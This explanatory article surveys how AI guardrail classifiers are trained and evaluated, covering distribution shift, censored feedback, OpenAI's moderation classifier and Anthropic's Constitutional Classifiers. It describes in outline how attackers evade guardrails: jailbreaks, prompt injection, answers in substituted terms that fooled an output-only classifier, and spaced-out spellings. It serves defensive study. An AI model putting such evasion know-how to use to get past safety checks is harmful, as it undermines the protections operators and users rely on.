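# What AI guardrails learn from: developers' red-team attacks and failures seen in deployment

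## How a guardrail learns, and why the source of its examples matters

A guardrail is a separate classifier or rule system that screens the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI model and blocks whatever breaks the operator's rules. The guarded model usually has its own safety training and refuses many harmful requests unaided. But people keep finding jailbreaks, inputs written to make a model do what its rules forbid, and retraining a large model after each discovery is slow and expensive. A small guardrail is much quicker to update, which is one reason *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) gives for keeping it separate from the model.

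Most current guardrails learn from examples. Developers can produce these examples by attacking their own system before it is deployed, or collect them from failures that occur once it is in use. Much of what a guardrail later catches or misses depends on this choice.

### Where a guardrail sits

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, describes a guardrail as a function that takes content and returns "allow" or "block". The content may be the user's request, the model's answer, or the internal numbers the model computes while producing that answer. If the guardrail returns "block", the system replaces the answer with a refusal. An attack therefore succeeds only if the guardrail returns "allow" and the model still produces something harmful.

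Llama Guard, an early and widely copied example, is a language model fine-tuned to classify both requests and answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's guardrails for Gemini, which use small classifiers called probes, trained on the model's internal activations. Gemini computes these activations anyway, so the probes add almost no computation.

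Agents, which are AI models that use tools to do things like send email, edit files or buy things, need a further kind of check. Each message an agent writes may be harmless while its sequence of actions does damage. The instruction behind the damage may also come from a web page the agent has read rather than from its user, which is called prompt injection. Guardrails for agents therefore check traces of the agent's actions. *UniGuard* (2026) uses one such guardrail as a point of comparison, AgentDoG, which was built to diagnose risks that emerge over many steps of tool use.

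### Labelled examples and a threshold

Training starts from pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a piece of content and $y$ is its label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The classifier gives each $x$ a score between 0 and 1, and a loss function measures how far the score is from the label. With cross-entropy, the usual choice, the loss on a harmful request is 0.01 if the classifier scores it 0.99 and 4.6 if the classifier scores it 0.01. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters, over many passes through the examples, until the average loss is low.

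Developers pick a threshold and block everything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more innocent people, so the choice depends on which error the developers consider worse. Kramár and colleagues make this judgement explicit by minimising a weighted sum of error rates in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic instead set thresholds so that the guardrail refuses 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real user conversations with ChatGPT.

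Four measures are common in this field. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the guardrail catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly blocks. Precision is the share of blocked cases that were harmful, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports raw counts for a guardrail for agents in commercial use. In one configuration, the guardrail blocked 949 of the 996 turns it should have blocked and 36 of the 1,004 it should have let through. This gives a recall of 95.3%, a false positive rate of 3.6%, a precision of 96.3% and an F1 score of 95.8%. About half the turns in that test should have been blocked. The proportion in real traffic is very different, and that difference matters a great deal.

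### Two sources of examples

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) traces its use on language models to two studies from 2022. Ganguli and colleagues released 38,961 attack attempts written by people. Perez and colleagues had a second language model write the attacks, which drew tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot. Either kind counts as a builder-written attack if the system's own developers write, commission or generate it.

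Red-team attacks are convenient training data because developers can produce them before launch, when there is no user traffic to learn from. They come with labels, since whoever writes an attack knows what it is meant to achieve. Developers can also use a language model to write as many attacks as their budget allows.

Red-team examples include only attacks that someone thought to try. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that red-teaming establishes "the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible". They support this with a geometrical test. They trained three toxicity classifiers, drew boxes around the classifiers' internal representations of 10,000 known toxic texts, and proved that every arrangement of boxes contained points the classifier would score as harmless. These points are real features of the classifiers, but a point need not correspond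 to any sentence. Kezins and colleagues had no way to turn the points back into text, so nobody knows how many of them an attacker could reach by typing.

Deployment feedback is evidence of failure from real use, drawn from logged traffic, user reports and customer complaints. Unlike attacks written by a guardrail's builders, it comes from the same population of requests the guardrail has to judge. But it comes late, because someone must first suffer from a failure or at least notice it. It is also rare. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts to OpenAI's models and hateful threats in 0.017%. The feedback is unlabelled, because logs record requests and answers but not whether the exchange was harmful. It is private too, so when Piet and colleagues wanted to test jailbreak detectors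 on AI companies' own traffic, they had to assemble a substitute from public collections.

### What training on the wrong distribution does

Call the distribution of training examples $q$ and the distribution of cases in actual use $p$. For a guardrail $f$ with loss $\ell$, there are two expected losses:

$$R_q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad R_p(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

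Training reduces $R_q$, but $R_p$ is what affects users. Any difference between $p$ and $q$ is a distribution shift, which can make a guardrail miss far more harmful requests even when the harm stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe only on short inputs. It missed 10% of short cyberattack requests and 88% of similar requests placed inside very long inputs. After training on long inputs as well, the same design missed 1.3% of the requests in long inputs.

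If developers know how $p$ differs from $q$, they can try to correct for it by weighting each training example by $p(x,y)/q(x,y)$. Suppose role-play attacks make up 90% of the attacks in the training set but 60% of those in use, and attacks disguised as coding tasks make up 10% and 40%. Each role-play example then gets a weight of two thirds and each coding example a weight of four, and the weighted training loss equals the expected loss in use:

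$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(x,y)}{q(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right] = R_p(f).$$

The identity holds only if $q$ is above zero wherever $p$ is. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that weighting recovers the true loss when the training data covers everything that occurs in use, and that otherwise the weighted loss is always too low, by exactly the loss on the uncovered part. Suppose a third family of attacks appears in use but has no examples in training. With no examples to weight, the sum leaves out that family's loss, and the developers underestimate the guardrail's total loss.

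A better learning algorithm cannot solve this problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives a short proof. Suppose a set of inputs $A$ never occurs in training but does occur in use, and consider two worlds whose correct labels agree outside $A$ and are opposite inside it. The training data is identical in both worlds, so any learner that relies on that data alone produces the same guardrail in both, and that guardrail is wrong about $A$ in at least one of them.

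A guardrail can often catch attacks it has never seen, because new attacks tend to share features with old ones. The proof only rules out a guarantee that it will. Assumptions built into the classifier can also make up for missing data. Kramár and colleagues tried a probe that scores short windows of text and takes the highest score, which assumes that a harmful passage is harmful wherever it appears. Although this probe was trained only on short inputs, it missed just 3% of the long attacks. But someone had to notice the problem with long inputs before choosing that design.

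Weighting also works less well in practice than in theory. If $q$ is tiny but not zero, a few examples get very large weights, and the estimate depends heavily on each of them. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that in standard neural networks the weights affect the model early in training, but their effect fades until the result is mostly indistinguishable from unweighted training. For a guardrail, getting examples of the missing kind usually helps more than reweighting the existing ones.

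### The distribution moves once the guardrail is live

So far we have treated $p$ as fixed, but attackers change it in response to the guardrail. *Performative Prediction* (2020) supplies the standard framework, in which the distribution depends on the deployed model, so that $p$ becomes $p_f$. In the version with strategic users, a person who starts with input $x$ submits the altered input $x'$ that maximises $u(x', f) - c(x', x)$, the benefit of how the classifier treats $x'$ minus the cost of changing $x$ into it. For a guardrail, this means that blocking one phrasing makes it rarer and leads its users to look for another. This differs from ordinary drift because attackers deliberately search for inputs that get through, and those lie disproportionately where the training data was sparse.

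Jailbreaks change over time, and a guardrail can miss more of them even when attackers aren't trying to evade it. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and did not update it. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Their setup assumes that attackers do not know the detector exists, so the miss rate would probably rise more for a guardrail that attackers can probe.

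A guardrail can be retrained repeatedly on the latest data as attackers adapt. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) restates the main theorem on when such retraining converges to a stable model, one that is optimal for the data distribution that results from its own deployment. Retraining converges if the loss is well behaved and the population reacts only mildly to changes in the model. The exact condition is $\epsilon\beta/\gamma < 1$, where $\epsilon$ bounds how far the distribution moves per unit of change in the model, $\beta$ bounds how fast the loss gradient changes with the data, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly convex the loss is in the model's parameters. Deep networks do not have convex losses, and an attacker who switches to a wholly new technique is reacting strongly. The theorem also assumes that the correct label is known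 for every case, including the ones the guardrail let through.

### Censored feedback

Those labels are mostly missing. When a guardrail blocks a request, a reviewer can look at it or the user may complain, but a harmful request that it misses looks like the rest of the traffic. Feedback of this kind is censored, meaning that the guardrail's own decisions determine which of its mistakes anyone sees.

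Learning theorists call this the apple tasting problem. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) retells the story behind the name, in which a worker in a packing plant must pick out rotten apples by sight. The worker can check a guess only by tasting the apple, which then cannot be sold. Fraud detection works the same way, since a bank learns whether a payment was fraudulent by investigating it. Spam filters have the reverse problem. Users rarely look in the spam folder, as *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) notes, so wrongly blocked messages go unnoticed.

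This problem gets worse when harm is rare. For example, a hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 200 are harmful, and its guardrail has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 180 | about 1,000 | about 1,180 |
| Passed | 20 | about 998,800 | about 998,820 |
| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 15% of the blocked requests are harmful. The guardrail's F1 score on this traffic is 26%, but it would be 95% on a test set that was half harmful and half harmless. A good F1 on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to what reviewers will find in their queue.

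The passed requests are harder to audit. They contain 20 misses, about one in 50,000. A random audit of 10,000 finds 0.2 misses on average, and about four in five such audits find none. Reviewers would have to read about 50,000 requests to find one miss on average, which would take over 400 hours at thirty seconds each. They would also have to make almost no errors. If they wrongly marked one harmless request in a thousand as harmful, an audit of 10,000 would return about ten false alarms and an average of 0.2 real misses.

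The operator also can't calculate recall from the blocked requests alone. The 180 harmful requests that the guardrail blocked would look the same if the day had brought 400 and it had missed the other 220.

*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a content-quality filter at Pinterest with this structure. The filter passes items that score below a threshold and sends the rest to human reviewers. Reviewers label nearly everything they receive, but passed items get a label mainly when an audit selects them. Gao and colleagues warn that naive retraining on such data can amplify blind spots. They correct for this by recording each item's chance of selection and weighting the item by the inverse, so that an item with a one-in-a-hundred chance counts as a hundred. This removes the bias, but it cannot make up for an audit that finds nothing. In the invented service, the weighted estimate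 of the day's misses would be zero on most days and about 100 on most of the others, when the true number is 20.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if developers ignore the problem and retrain on whatever labels they have, the result can be as wrong as the model allows. In their example, every case is positive, and a single feature has one value in 90% of cases and another in the remaining 10%. The deployed model flags only the 10% and is retrained on their labels, which are all positive. It then classifies the other 90% as negative, with as much confidence as its parameter range permits. Training on all the labels would have pushed it towards classifying them as positive.

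A system in this state can appear to perform well when it is tested only on data it has collected itself. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) simulated a lender whose first training set had no successful borrowers from a group that made up 15% of applicants. The model rejected the whole group, so it never collected an example of one of them repaying, and it kept rejecting them through every round of retraining. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was 0.811 on the data it had collected, but 0.660 on an unbiased sample.

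Chien and colleagues suggest randomised exploration as one remedy, which means deciding some cases by chance in order to learn their labels. For a guardrail, this is the random audit, and the arithmetic above applies. Auditing only requests that scored just under the threshold finds more misses per hour, but it can't find misses that scored well below it. User reports bypass the guardrail's scores entirely, but they depend on who reports, and attackers can file false ones.

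### Three kinds of unforeseen failure

Designers fail to foresee things for different reasons, and more examples help with some of them much more than with others.

The most studied case is a known harm in an unfamiliar form. The rules cover the request and the training set contains the same harm, but the wording, language, length or disguise is new. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested open guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was 33.8%. Part of that gap may reflect difficulty, since the public prompts state their harm openly and the new ones place it in a professional context. The correct label was clear in both sets. Developers can address this kind of failure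 by generating more forms of the same harm for training. Flagging unfamiliar inputs for a closer look, as the guardrail AdaptiveGuard does, can also help because the new form may be detectable.

An unfamiliar harm in an ordinary form gives no such signal. Suppose an employee asks a company's AI agent to forward a customer file to a colleague in another department. The agent handles similar requests all day, and this one is harmful only because of a confidentiality agreement that nobody told the guardrail's developers about. Statisticians call this concept shift, meaning that the inputs are familiar but the rule connecting them to labels differs from the one in training. For jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that the mix of requests changes over time but the label of any given request does not. Generating more attacks from the existing rules will not produce the missing rule,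 so someone who knows about the agreement has to object before the guardrail can learn it.

Lastly, a guardrail cannot detect some failures because of what it is shown or how it is connected to the system. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one look identical in the guardrail's input, it must treat them alike, however many labelled examples it has had. Anthropic ran into this with a classifier that read only the guarded model's answers. Attackers got the model to answer in substituted terms whose meaning depended on the request, so the answer alone looked harmless. Cunningham and colleagues responded by letting the classifier read the answer together with the request. Red-teamers then found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the older arrangement. That is about half the rate, though two cases are not many to base a rate on. The developers did not specially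 train a classifier to read the whole exchange, but reused the one they already ran on requests.

The way a guardrail is connected to the rest of a system can also cause harmless requests to be blocked. In *Persona Guardrail*, the operators save time and computing power by rejecting any request longer than the guardrail's context limit before the guardrail reads it. A harmless document over that limit is therefore always rejected, and retraining the guardrail cannot change that.

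## OpenAI's moderation classifier: public and synthetic examples compared with production traffic

In 2022 OpenAI launched its Moderation API, which scores text for harmful content. Developers can send it a user's request or a model's answer and use the scores to decide whether to block the text. Markov and colleagues, who built the classifier behind the service, trained versions of it on different sources of data and tested each on production traffic, the requests and answers that pass through a system in real use. Companies rarely publish this kind of comparison.

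To build the classifier, OpenAI replaced the last layer of a small GPT model with eight small networks, each scoring one category of harm. Five categories were sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three covered the most severe cases: sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens or calls for violence, and graphic violence.

### Finding rare examples

Markov and colleagues needed harmful texts to train the classifier that would find more of them in traffic. Public datasets helped in some categories, but the team found little public data on self-harm or graphic violence. They filled the gap with synthetic texts, which GPT-3 wrote from templates. A self-harm template fixed the topic and varied details such as the narrator, the type of text and the quality of the writing. It also included an instruction to avoid the term "self-harm", which the classifier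 could otherwise have relied on as an easy cue. The synthetic texts helped to train the first version of the classifier and the people who would label later data.

After this cold start, Markov and colleagues collected examples from traffic in rounds. Each time, they drew a large random sample, masked personal information and scored every text with the latest classifier. They then picked some texts at random, some with a high score in a category, and some with a score close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Using the current classifier to help choose what people label next is called active learning. They also made the selection more even across groups of texts with different metadata by weighting each group by the square root of its size, so a group 100 times larger than another got only 10 times the weight.

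Finding harmful examples by random sampling alone would have been very slow. Annotators reading 10,000 random prompts from production traffic would have found about four examples of self-harm and two of threatening hate.

To measure the benefit of active learning, Markov and colleagues ran the process twice from the same 6,000 public examples, once with active learning and once with random sampling. In each of three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 production texts and annotators labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were harmful in some way, against 3.4% of the random ones. Depending on the category, active learning found 10 to 22 times as many harmful examples as random sampling. For self-harm, the share was 1.85% with active learning and 0.09% with random sampling. The classifier trained with active learning also improved more in every category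 than the one trained on random samples.

Active learning, however, misses harm that the classifier scores near zero, as does an audit of requests that scored just under the threshold. Examples of such harm can enter the training set only through the randomly chosen part of the sample. Active learning is therefore much better at adding examples of known categories than at discovering new ones.

To check the labels, auditors relabelled 10 texts per category that annotators had marked as harmful and 10 that the classifier had scored above 0.5. Random audits would have been of little use, because annotators who marked everything as harmless would have been right about almost every text. Markov and colleagues also periodically split the training set in two, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other half. They flagged every text on which the classifier and the human label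 disagreed, and audited some of the flagged texts. If more than 30% of the audited texts had the wrong label, annotators relabelled all the flagged texts. Neither check would catch a harmful text that both the annotator and the classifier had rated harmless.

### What each source added

For the main comparison, Markov and colleagues built three training sets. The first contained about 90,000 public examples, taken from academic datasets and from web pages that their own annotators had labelled. The second added 69,000 synthetic examples to these, and the third added a further 60,000 labelled examples from production traffic. They tested the resulting classifiers on a validation set of about 5,500 production texts.

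Their measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), also called average precision. It summarises how well a classifier ranks harmful texts above harmless ones, without fixing a threshold. Suppose a test set of 1,000 texts contains three harmful ones, and the classifier ranks them 1st, 4th and 10th. When the threshold is just low enough to catch the first, precision is 1/1. It is 2/4 when the second is caught and 3/10 when the third is, so the average precision is

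$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{4}+\frac{3}{10}\right)=0.6.$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of harmful texts in the test set, which is 0.003 here. The table gives the average of three training runs and includes a variant that used unlabeled production traffic.

| Category | Public | Public, plus unlabelled traffic | Public and synthetic | Public, synthetic and labelled traffic |
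|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.369 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.759 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

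Adding labelled traffic improved every category, and the gain was largest for self-harm, where the score rose from 0.086 to 0.621. The synthetic examples had raised that score by only 0.023, and they made the classifier worse at detecting graphic violence.

The unlabelled variant shows that part of the trouble was simply that traffic looks different from public text. Production texts were usually much longer than the public ones, and often included worked examples that a developer had written to show the model what to do. Markov and colleagues used 100,000 unlabelled production texts to make the classifier less sensitive to such differences. The classifier first turns each text $x$ into a list of numbers, $f_z(x)$. A second network, the critic $f_d$, tries to score public texts $D_s$ and production texts $D_t$ differently on average:

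$$\mathcal{L}_d = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_s} f_d(f_z(x)) - \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_t} f_d(f_z(x))\,\right|.$$

Training adjusts the critic to widen this gap and the classifier to narrow it. The classifier must also keep its ordinary loss on labelled examples, $\mathcal{L}_c$, low:

$$\min_{\theta_z,\theta_c}\left\{\mathcal{L}_c + \lambda \max_{\theta_d}\mathcal{L}_d\right\}, \qquad \lambda = 0.01.$$

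If this works, the classifier learns to rely on features that public and production texts share. With public labels only, the technique raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281, and it beat the 69,000 synthetic examples in five of the eight categories. It helped much less once the training data included labelled production traffic. The self-harm score then rose only from 0.621 to 0.632, and the hate score fell from 0.843 to 0.818.

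### How fair the comparison was

The three training sets differ in size as well as source, with roughly 90,000, 159,000 and 219,000 examples. Size alone is unlikely to explain the results, because the synthetic addition was larger than the production one but helped less in seven of the eight categories, all except sexual content involving minors. Markov and colleagues always added production traffic last and did not report a classifier trained on only public and production examples, so these figures don't show how much the synthetic data still contributed once production traffic was included. A cleaner test would have trained on equal numbers of examples from each source.

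The comparison may also be unfair to synthetic data. Markov and colleagues describe 69,000 synthetic examples made to correct a bias in hate detection, and credit them with the same rise from 0.417 to 0.551 that appears in the table, so the synthetic set seems to have been mostly sentences about hate. If so, its poor result on self-harm is weak evidence of how well 69,000 good synthetic examples of self-harm would have worked. In separate work on rare categories, they had GPT-3 write new texts modelled on real harmful ones and sent the results to annotators, which brought what they call a "nontrivial" improvement. They also generated twice as many examples as they had labelled ones and assumed that each text matched its prompt. That made the classifier worse, which suggests that synthetic data was useful largely because people had labelled it.

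Labels also complicate the comparison. OpenAI's annotators applied OpenAI's definitions to the production examples, whereas the academic datasets used their own. This difference seemed to matter when Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Perspective, a comment-moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit. On hate in OpenAI's public test set, their classifier scored 0.797 and Perspective scored 0.691. On toxic comments in Jigsaw's test set, Perspective scored 0.977 and their classifier scored 0.930, even though OpenAI had trained on some of Jigsaw's data. Some of the benefit of production traffic may therefore come from consistent labels.

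The scores for rare categories may also be unstable. Markov and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 5,500 validation texts. If they chose them at random, the set would contain about five texts on self-harm and one or two with threatening hate, based on the rates they found in random samples. In a category with five harmful texts, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the average precision by about 0.2. The improvement across all eight categories is therefore better evidence than any single score.

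A test on production traffic favours classifiers trained on production traffic. It is the right test for ordinary use because it measures performance on the requests the classifier will actually receive. But determined attackers send so few of those requests that a classifier could miss all of theirs and still score well, so the test is a poor measure of resistance to them.

Markov and colleagues had some evidence that their classifier was weak against evasion. To see which words and word fragments it relied on, they took training examples that it scored as harmful and deleted pieces until the score fell below 0.8. On average, this cut a text from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. Reviewing the other 3%, they found that the classifier was bad at handling typing errors and deliberately altered spellings. For example, it did not recognize a slur as a word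 when there were spaces between its letters.

### What red-teaming found

Before each release, OpenAI staff red-teamed the classifier to find weaknesses the test data had not revealed. They found it gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" sign, probably because many of the hateful examples in the academic datasets were short tweets. It also reacted to words that can refer to race, giving high scores to a sentence about hating black people and to one about hating black cats, when it should have flagged only the first. An earlier version had confidently classified the phrase "black women" as hateful.

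In both cases the classifier wrongly flagged harmless text, and at least the "#" problem came from the public data. Some of the damage probably already showed in the production scores, since the hate score rose after the repair. But developers can't tell from an average precision of 0.417 which words are causing the errors. The red-teamers could find out by changing one word at a time.

To fix this, Markov and colleagues wrote sentence templates that tended to trigger false alarms, such as a claim that some subject is selfish or foolish. They filled in the subject with either a demographic group or an object, such as a black blanket, and labelled the sentences about groups hateful and those about objects safe. A classifier can't get all of these right by reacting only to the insult or only to the word "black". It has to learn that the sentence is hateful when the insult is aimed at a demographic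 group. Markov and colleagues also changed the mix of text types in the training set.

Synthetic data suited this problem because the developers already knew the error and could write as many examples of it as they needed. Random traffic would have contained few such matched pairs. The repair was incomplete, though, and Markov and colleagues warn that the classifier may still give higher hate scores to texts containing the word "gay" and higher sexual scores to texts containing "her". They also considered their red-teaming too small, and planned to build a pipeline for it like the one they used to label traffic.

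### Consent, privacy and illegal material

Developers can't simply train on all their traffic. Markov and colleagues write that OpenAI obtained consent from every customer whose data it used to train the classifier, and let customers opt out. An API customer is often another developer, whose users may have written the text. Opting out also changes the sample. If hospitals and law firms opted out more often than games companies, for example, the training data would contain too little medical and legal text, and the classifier might handle such text worse.

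OpenAI did not release the production test set, for privacy and legal reasons. Other researchers therefore can't reproduce the scores in the table above, which are the evidence for the value of production traffic. OpenAI did publish a test set made from public web text and model-written examples, which researchers can use to compare classifiers.

The limits are much stricter for images of child sexual abuse. Possessing them is a crime in most of the world, so developers cannot collect or generate their own training set. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for such images. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI trained and tested it on access-controlled data from past cases, through a partnership with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

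These examples come from real abuse, but OpenAI depends on what another organisation has recorded. The classifier's main signal caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 85% to 90% for the other racial groups reported. The cause is unknown, and Rodriguez and colleagues call on OpenAI to investigate it. They expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's national database, to perform differently. They also note that other developers publish no comparable figures for their classifiers, so nobody knows whether those do any better.

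### OpenAI's moderation models since 2022

OpenAI replaced the original classifier in September 2024 with a model built on GPT-4o, which it described in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). The new model accepts images as well as text and has two new categories for advice on wrongdoing. It is also much better on non-English text, which made up only about 5% of the 2022 training set. In a test of 40 languages, it scored 42% higher than its predecessor. The announcement does not describe the new model's training data.

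OpenAI disclosed a little more in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). It lists de-identified real-world data, active learning, expert annotation and targeted synthetic data, which are essentially the same data sources and methods as in 2022. It does not give the size of the training set or the share from each source. Its only figure for the effect of any of this data is the previously reported rise in the hate score from 0.417 to 0.551.

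The same document reports the newer model's scores on OpenAI's public test set, but none on production traffic. The model scored 0.832 on harassment, compared with 0.619 for the 2022 classifier, and 0.822 on graphic violence, compared with 0.606. The score for hate was almost unchanged, at 0.790 compared with 0.797. OpenAI has revised some category definitions since 2022, so small differences mean little.

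In late 2026, OpenAI's developer documentation still lists this model for general moderation, alongside the much newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The older model's categories all describe harmful content, such as threats or instructions for self-harm. None covers jailbreaks or prompt injection, so the model isn't meant to detect a manipulative request that contains nothing harmful in itself.

OpenAI has also developed a different kind of guardrail, which reads a written policy along with the content and reasons about whether the content breaks it. It released open versions in October 2025, described in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). They are based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding a model for reaching the same judgements as human experts. OpenAI can change the policy by editing its text, without collecting new examples and retraining. This makes it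 quicker to respond to a new harm, though someone still has to notice the harm and write the rule. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies of this kind for protecting teenagers, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the open models have an F1 score of 82.9% on the 2022 public test set, about the same as Safety Reasoner's 82.8%. In a harder internal test, the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right on all of them. Safety Reasoner was correct 52.2% of the time and the larger open model 46.3%. The report gives few details of the data used to fine-tune the open models. OpenAI added no further biological or cybersecurity material but included examples of conflicting instructions to teach the models whose instructions take priority.

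OpenAI still uses classifiers trained on labelled examples alongside these models. Reasoning about every message is slow and expensive, so for subjects such as biology and self-harm OpenAI first runs small classifiers like those in the Moderation API, and Safety Reasoner reviews only what they select. OpenAI sets these classifiers to catch as much as possible because Safety Reasoner doesn't review the harmful messages they miss. OpenAI has also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform the open models when those models work from the written policy alone.

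## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: training on attacks generated from written rules

OpenAI's classifier improved most when it learned from labelled traffic, but some harms are too rare and too dangerous to learn about that way. Few people ask a chatbot for help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and a company can't wait for one of them to succeed. Anthropic therefore wrote down what its guardrail should block and allow, and had a language model generate training examples from those rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version.

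Anthropic mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most forbidden requests in a domain. These matter because making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would need reliable help with nearly all of them.

### From written rules to two classifiers

The method starts with a constitution, a list of rules in plain English. The constitution for chemical weapons forbids, for example, help with obtaining, producing or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. A second list sets out what the guardrail should treat as harmless, such as explaining school chemistry or the properties of household products. This list also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing, because Sharma and colleagues wanted this guardrail to detect only chemical weapons.

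A version of Claude that has not learned to refuse then writes requests covering the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. The model writes each text to fit a category, so the text comes with a label. Another model removes any refusals.

Sharma and colleagues then augmented the texts, changing their form but keeping their meaning. They translated and paraphrased them, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combined several such changes in one text. For automated red-teaming, they gave a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and asked it to write new attacks, including very long ones and ones spread over several turns. The model only followed instructions and, unlike attack generators trained by reinforcement learning, did not learn from which attacks succeeded.

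The training set also needs ordinary harmless text. Sharma and colleagues got theirs from contractors and used no production traffic. They used real conversations only later, to help set the thresholds (with WildChat) and to count refusals (on traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service).

Including examples generated from the list of harmless categories improved robustness to attacks by over 40%, even though the training set already contained the contractors' harmless text. A classifier that confuses ordinary chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid blocking students, so it misses more attacks.

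Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the guarded model generates it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

The label $y$ describes the whole answer, so at each token $t$ the output classifier has to predict $y$ from the part written so far. If $\sigma(z_t)$ is its score at token $t$, the prediction used in training is

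$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t}\sigma(z_\tau).$$

At first $\omega$ is 0, and the classifier learns from its score at every token. Over the first three quarters of training, $\omega$ rises to 1, and the prediction becomes the highest score so far in the answer. This matches how the guardrail works in use, where a single score above the threshold ends the answer. Training on the maximum from the start would be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would affect what the classifier learns.

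A streaming classifier can correctly flag an answer as harmful but stop it too late. Sharma and colleagues checked for this on 10,000 jailbreak attempts by cutting each blocked answer at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, the user would already have seen harmful information.

### A bounty, an automated test and a public demonstration

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered CBRN weapons in general. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, it invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that these participants spent 4,720 hours on the test, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic cites more than 3,000 hours.

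An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports had successful answers to all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had successful answers to more than five questions, and the best participant succeeded on six across all of their reports.

But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which would make it useless as a product. The bounty showed that an extremely cautious guardrail could withstand thousands of hours of attack, but not whether a usable one could.

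The programmer Simon Willison objected to the goal itself, since a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues have a partial reply, a simple model of a project in which every step must succeed. They assume that someone with an unguarded model completes each step with a probability of 95%. Against the guardrail, the attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and half the detail 40% of the time, and half the detail gives only a 50% chance. The average chance per step is then

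$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77.$$

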